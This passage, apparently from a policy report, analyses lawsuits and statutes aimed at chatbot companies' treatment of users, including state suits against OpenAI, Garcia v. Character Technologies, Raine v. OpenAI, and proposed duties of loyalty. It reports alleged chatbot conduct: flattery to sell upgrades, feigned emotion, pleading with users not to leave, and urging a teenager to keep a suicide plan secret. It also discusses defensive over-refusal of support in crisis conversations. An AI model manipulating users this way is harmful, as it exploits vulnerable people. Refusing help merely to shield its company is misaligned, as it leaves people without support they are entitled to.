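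Real hindsight would be better evidence than the world model's predictions. A company could ask consenting users how things turned out a week and three months after a conversation, and train on their answers. This would take longer, and the people the company had harmed most might not reply. A practical compromise is to check the world model's predictions against those follow-ups, and to stop using the world model for topics, such as break-ups or bereavement, where it repeatedly predicts the wrong outcome.

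## Holding companies to their users' interests through law

A company that adopts any of these changes voluntarily can drop it when growth slows. A court or regulator can make a change binding, but it usually has to answer a narrower question than whether the company served its users. The table shows the question to be decided under each legal route and how much the company can still decide for itself.

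| Legal route | What the other side must prove | What it can produce | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The company misled consumers about something that matters to their choices | Corrected claims, penalties, refunds | Any behaviour it describes honestly |
| Unfairness | A practice causes substantial harm that users can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh | An order to stop the practice, penalties | Harm that is slight or hard to measure |
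| Product liability and negligence | A defect or a lack of reasonable care caused an injury | Damages for the injured person or their family | Harm that falls short of a provable injury |
| Chatbot statutes | The company broke a listed rule | Penalties, orders, sometimes damages | Whatever the list omits |
| Duty of loyalty, mostly a proposal | The company put its own interests ahead of the user's | Depends on the law | Honest mistakes |

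### Consumer protection suits

American states have mostly used their consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, and Texas followed on 23 October.

In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's sycophancy to manipulate users into deeper conversations, that ChatGPT imitates emotion to win their trust, and that it keeps suggesting new things to talk about. The state says OpenAI gains training data, more expensive subscriptions and a higher market value from this engagement.

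The most useful example in Florida's complaint is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him he would need a paid plan to develop it, and he upgraded immediately. A former OpenAI safety researcher found flattery in 91% of the exchanges he examined. One sale doesn't show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to sell upgrades this way, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over the launch criteria and test results that would show whether it did.

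Some of Florida's other evidence is weaker. The state cites the finding that heavier ChatGPT users were lonelier after a month, which is only a correlation. It also cites a Washington Post analysis in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but "yes" is often the right answer. The state treats sycophancy as a deliberate feature, whereas OpenAI calls its flattering 2025 update a mistake. Whether the sycophancy was deliberate matters less to a claim of unfairness, which depends mainly on the harm.

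To meet the unfairness test, Florida claims that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh any benefits of using it. This will be hard to prove about a product with more than a billion users. A regulator could more easily challenge a single practice, such as a chatbot pleading with users who say goodbye. The benefit is small, since the user has already decided to leave, and users can't easily avoid a plea they don't expect. The regulator would still have to show substantial harm. One plea takes up only a minute or so of a user's time, so the case would depend on the harm added up over many nights or across millions of people.

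The October suits make similar claims. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or authorities. Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings.

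OpenAI replies that it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. The average is a poor measure of use among the teenagers the states are worried about. If 95 in every 100 teenagers spent five minutes a day and the other five spent three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes.

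The Texas attorney general alleges that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human emotions "to earn the trust and further engagement of its users", according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Texas Tribune's request for comment. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that the attorney general is running for the US Senate with the backing of Elon Musk, who competes with OpenAI. Politics may help explain the lawsuit's timing, but a court still has to decide whether the allegations are true.

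### What consumer protection can and can't change

The states want money and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, and repayments to users, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The total depends on how a court counts violations. For example, if a million people saw 50 misleading advertisements, the basic maximum would be $500,000 if the court counted each advertisement as a violation and $10 billion if it counted each person who saw them.

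Some of Arkansas's requests have little to do with emotional support, such as its request that OpenAI stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. In a settlement, the state could give up changes to supportive conversations in return for concessions on advanced models. An assessor should therefore read the final order rather than assume that a large payment fixed the problem described in the complaint.

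Settlements can change products. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it. OpenAI says it wants states to make policies for the whole AI industry, and a shared rule would stop a less careful competitor from gaining an advantage. The states answer that they can't wait for one. The Kansas attorney general, Kris Kobach, told reporters that members of Congress had introduced more than 150 bills and that most hadn't received even a committee vote.

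Deception law is also limited because a company can comply by changing what it says. If a companion app advertises a character that cares about its users, a court might order the company to stop making the claim, but the character could still plead with users to stay whenever they say goodbye. Labels may not help much either, since they barely reduced the persuasive chatbot's effect in the eBook experiment.

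Companies that publish detailed promises also expose themselves to more legal claims. OpenAI says that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and a state could check that statement against the company's internal records. A company that promises nothing is harder to accuse of lying. If courts punished only broken promises, cautious lawyers would advise companies to publish less about how their chatbots should behave. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring companies to publish this information, or by bringing unfairness claims, which don't depend on what a company promised.

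Lawsuits also reveal facts that audits can't. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 and released previously redacted parts of its complaint in October. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes an allegation that a chatbot told a user worried about their weight to starve. The state says another user emailed the company's help centre in March 2025 to report a chatbot's abusive replies. If the email is genuine, Character.AI can't easily claim that nobody had told it about such behaviour.

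Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for people in crisis. Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but a short trial by one journalist can't rule out something that happens rarely or in long conversations.

The US Federal Trade Commission can gather similar evidence without suing, because it has the power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025, it used this power to order seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm and how they make money from engagement. Such an inquiry can reveal how companies choose between versions of a chatbot, but it doesn't force them to change anything.

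### When a conversation counts as a product

Injured people can sue for product liability or negligence. In a product liability case, they must show that a defect in the product harmed them. To decide whether a design is defective, some states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, while others ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A negligence case depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

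The leading ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with its characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the First Amendment protected the characters' words as speech.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

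This decision was important but limited. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway didn't decide whether the design was defective or caused the death. Other courts don't have to follow her decision. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

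Support behaviour is hard to place on either side of Conway's line between design choices and ideas. A missing age check is clearly a design choice, and an opinion about divorce is clearly an idea. But if a company's character sounds wounded whenever someone says goodnight, the reply is made of words, while the tendency to produce it comes from training or instructions. A plaintiff would do better to challenge that tendency, using repeated tests and the company's records, than to ask a jury to condemn one sentence. A court could then order the company to stop rewarding such replies in training without banning any opinion.

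*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the question of causation more sharply. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. As Florida recounts their allegations, ChatGPT helped him plan his death and, when he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone might find it, asked him not to. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

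Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can refer someone to help a hundred times and still encourage him to keep his plan secret. The jury would have to decide whether the user would probably have lived if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT differently, for example to stop discussing methods. Studies of thousands of users can't settle what would have happened to one person, but the messages may show what he was considering and how the replies affected him.

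Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and his lawyers allege that ChatGPT is designed to maximise engagement. The organisation expects the suits to join *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco that groups related cases so the court can handle them more efficiently.

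None of the lawsuits described here has produced a judgment that a chatbot company is liable for how it supported a user. Italy's data protection authority did fine the owner of the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025, but over its use of personal data and its age checks.

Even if families won a series of lawsuits, some harms would still have no legal remedy. The woman whose partner has moved out could talk to a chatbot every night for a month, lose touch with her sister and regret it, and still have no injury for which a court would award damages.

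### When the company runs out of money

Damages deter a company only if it expects to survive long enough to pay them. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company as citing high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Running a chatbot was expensive even without lawsuits, so the filing doesn't show that lawsuits alone caused the bankruptcy.

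When a company files under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law used to reorganise or sell a business, most private lawsuits against it pause immediately. People with unpaid claims usually have to wait alongside its other creditors. Regulators have more freedom, so Kentucky can generally continue a case to enforce its consumer laws and win an order or a penalty, but it can't collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy.

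The technology may outlast the company. Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to it at $20 million and is hiring much of the staff, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Buyers in bankruptcy can often acquire assets free of old claims, and a judgment against the old company may reach only its remaining money. A state that wants to protect current users should therefore ask for terms that bind whoever operates the characters next.

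### Rules written for chatbots

A specific statute avoids some of these difficulties because a regulator only has to show that the company broke a rule, without proving that a chatbot changed the course of someone's life. The choice of rules then matters a great deal, and most lawmakers have begun with rules on crises and disclosure.

| Law | Crisis response | Disclosure | Engagement-seeking design |
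|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Companies must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help | Users must hear that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and every three hours if it continues | No general limit |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Companies must have a suicide-prevention protocol and publish it | Required if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human | Break reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors |
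| Utah's law on mental health chatbots, in force since May 2025 | No comparable duty to detect a crisis | Users must hear that the chatbot is an AI | Limits on using what people confide to target advertising |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation in force since February 2025 | None in the ban | A separate article covers it | Bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm or are likely to |
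| China's rules on humanlike AI, as drafted in December 2025 | A person must take over when a user expresses an intention to die by suicide | Required | Companies may not aim to create dependence or obstruct users who want to leave |

New York and California both define companion chatbots partly by what they can do, so a general assistant may fall under these laws if it remembers users and sustains a relationship with them. This is sensible, since much emotional use happens on general assistants. But a company can dispute whether its product qualifies, so an auditor should find out which products each company considers covered.

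New York's law lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while California's lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The $1,000 minimum gives people a reason to sue over small losses, although they still have to show an injury. From July 2027, California will also require companies to report how often they referred users to crisis services. A high count could mean that many users were in distress or that the chatbot was too quick to refer them, so regulators will also need to read samples of the conversations.

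An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more, but lawmakers removed this requirement before passing the bill. As a result, a character that pleads with the lonely man to stay may comply with both states' companion laws, as long as it reminds him when required that it isn't human.

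The draft Chinese rules deal most directly with a user who tries to say goodnight, because they would require a service to let him leave when he asks. They would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. An assessor should check these provisions against the version in force. A rule against obstructing exit is easier to enforce than one against making dependence a design goal, because an auditor can see obstruction in a transcript but has to infer a goal from internal records. The Chinese rules also come with state control over what chatbots may discuss, but another country could adopt the right to leave without that control.

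The EU's ban on manipulation applies only when an AI system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. That choice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A chatbot that pleads with users not to leave might meet every condition of the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation except significant harm, since an extra minute of chat hardly qualifies. A regulator would need evidence that people had lost sleep or friends over months. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It doesn't mention loneliness or grief, so a regulator would have to argue that they are part of someone's social situation.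 The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to address manipulative and addictive design more directly, and might cover a product that wears people down gradually.

Several American states have also limited AI therapy. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada forbids companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. These laws target the mistaken belief that a chatbot is a qualified therapist. They do less about a general assistant that never claims to be a therapist but discusses someone's depression every night. A broad reading of the Illinois law could also take support away from people who can't afford a licensed therapist.

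### Care and loyalty

Specific rules and injury lawsuits both leave much of a company's ordinary conduct unregulated. A broader duty could cover more of it. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A duty of loyalty also requires it to put the user's interests ahead of its own.

The agent that offers the woman a hotel for the weekend, instead of suggesting her sister, shows how a duty of care differs from a duty of loyalty. If the hotel is safe and she can afford it, the company has probably met its duty of care, but it has breached a duty of loyalty if it let its commission on the booking decide the advice.

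The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison in 1947. If *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss, then leaving the precaution out is negligent when:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a safeguard for long conversations costs $20 million a year, the chatbot has 100 million users, and each death counts as a loss of $13 million, close to the value US regulators use. If the safeguard prevents one death a year for every 10 million users, it prevents ten deaths, a benefit of $130 million, and the company should adopt it. If it prevents one for every 100 million, the benefit is $13 million, less than the safeguard costs, and the company doesn't have to adopt it under the formula. Juries rarely calculate like this, but the example shows how much the result depends on *P*. No trial described earlier was large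 enough to distinguish these two rates.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a federal duty of care towards minors. Companies would have to prevent and reduce reasonably foreseeable harms, test their chatbots for risks to minors, and publish the results. The group points out that no federal law specifically requires such testing. The testing requirement is the most valuable part of the proposal, because without it a company might do better in court if it had never measured the risk. But the proposal wouldn't protect adults, and a duty of care alone wouldn't settle the case of the hotel.

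Doctors and lawyers already owe both duties. A doctor must treat patients as competently as other doctors would, and must also tell them about personal interests that could affect medical decisions. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court applied this disclosure requirement to a doctor who had research and financial interests in a patient's cells. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers must give candid advice even when clients would rather not hear it. If a lawyer's own interests might seriously limit that advice, the lawyer needs the client's informed written consent, and for some serious conflicts even consent is not enough.

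These professions also show that people can owe loyalty to those who pay them. A lawyer who charges by the hour earns more when a case drags on, and a private therapist earns more when a patient keeps coming. The law lets both charge these fees but forbids advice meant to increase them. Similarly, a chatbot company could charge $20 a month and still owe its users loyalty.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued since the 2010s that some online companies should count as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers, because people depend on them, confide in them and can't check what they do. His proposal mostly concerned personal data. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a duty of loyalty that also covers how companies design their products. Both arguments fit supportive chatbots at least as well as social networks, since people confide things in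 chatbots that few would tell a social network.

For supportive chatbots, loyalty could mean that a company may not:

- use what people confide in distress to sell them things;
- hide a commission behind personal advice;
- release a version because it brings people back when the company's own evidence shows that they are worse off;
- make it harder to leave after someone has said they want to.

The duty would need limits. Lawyers may not help their clients commit fraud, and a loyal chatbot shouldn't help the woman read her former partner's messages. Lawmakers would also have to divide the duty between developers and deployers. A deployer that writes a plea into its system prompt should be responsible for it, while the developer should be responsible for tendencies that the deployer couldn't detect or remove.

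### Whether a duty of loyalty would work

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's idea in 2019, arguing that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. If a company earns money by keeping users hooked, its directors can't fully serve both users and shareholders. This conflict is a good reason to doubt a vague promise of loyalty, but it is less of a problem for a clear legal duty, because directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable.

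OpenAI's main business is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. That makes it easier for the directors to justify putting users first. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so users can't.

In the United States, free speech protections are a serious obstacle to such laws. A law barring chatbots from expressing affection would restrict what people may hear, including adults who want to hear it. Comparing chatbots with doctors doesn't solve this, because the Supreme Court has refused to treat everything professionals say as a separate, less protected kind of speech. A loyalty law would be legally safer if it regulated business practices, such as taking hidden commissions, using people's confidences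 for advertising or choosing chatbot versions by how many users return. It would also protect users less, since a company that sincerely believed flattery was good for people could probably continue to offer it.

Companies can reasonably complain that "the user's best interests" is too vague to follow. Courts have given meaning to "reasonable care", which is also vague, but that took many decisions, and a start-up can't wait ten years to learn whether a closing question is legal. Lawmakers could forbid a short list of practices outright and let a regulator add examples. They could also protect a company that asked users in advance what they wanted and respected the answer, unless the company had evidence that the practice was doing serious harm.

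Liability could also make companies too cautious. Suppose a conversation about suicidal thoughts carries a one-in-a-million chance of a lawsuit that costs the company $10 million. The expected cost is $10, far more than the company earns from the conversation. Since people are unlikely to sue over comfort they didn't get, the company would save money by giving a hotline number and refusing to say more, even if an hour of talk were worth $50 to the person.

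A duty of loyalty would partly discourage refusals meant only to protect the company, because these also put the company's interests first. It would be hard to enforce, though, since a defensive refusal looks much like one made out of care for the user. Lawmakers could give companies some protection from lawsuits if they followed a tested crisis protocol and kept talking to the person. That protection should end if a company ignored signs that the protocol was failing. Otherwise, companies could keep it just by documenting that they had followed the protocol.

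It also matters who decides whether a company was loyal. A jury sees one terrible case and knows how it ended, so it may underestimate how reasonable the company's choice looked beforehand. A regulator can examine thousands of conversations but may lack staff or come under political pressure. An outside auditor can move faster but has a conflict of interest if the company pays it. A workable arrangement would have auditors test the product, the regulator set the rules and see the full results, and courts hear disputes.

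Those who enforce the law should not have to guess what each user would want on reflection, because much of the relevant evidence is in the company's own files. For example, a judge could see from those files that a company tested two replies to a lonely man's goodnight, learned that one kept people up against their wishes, and released that one. The judge would not need a theory of the man's true preferences.
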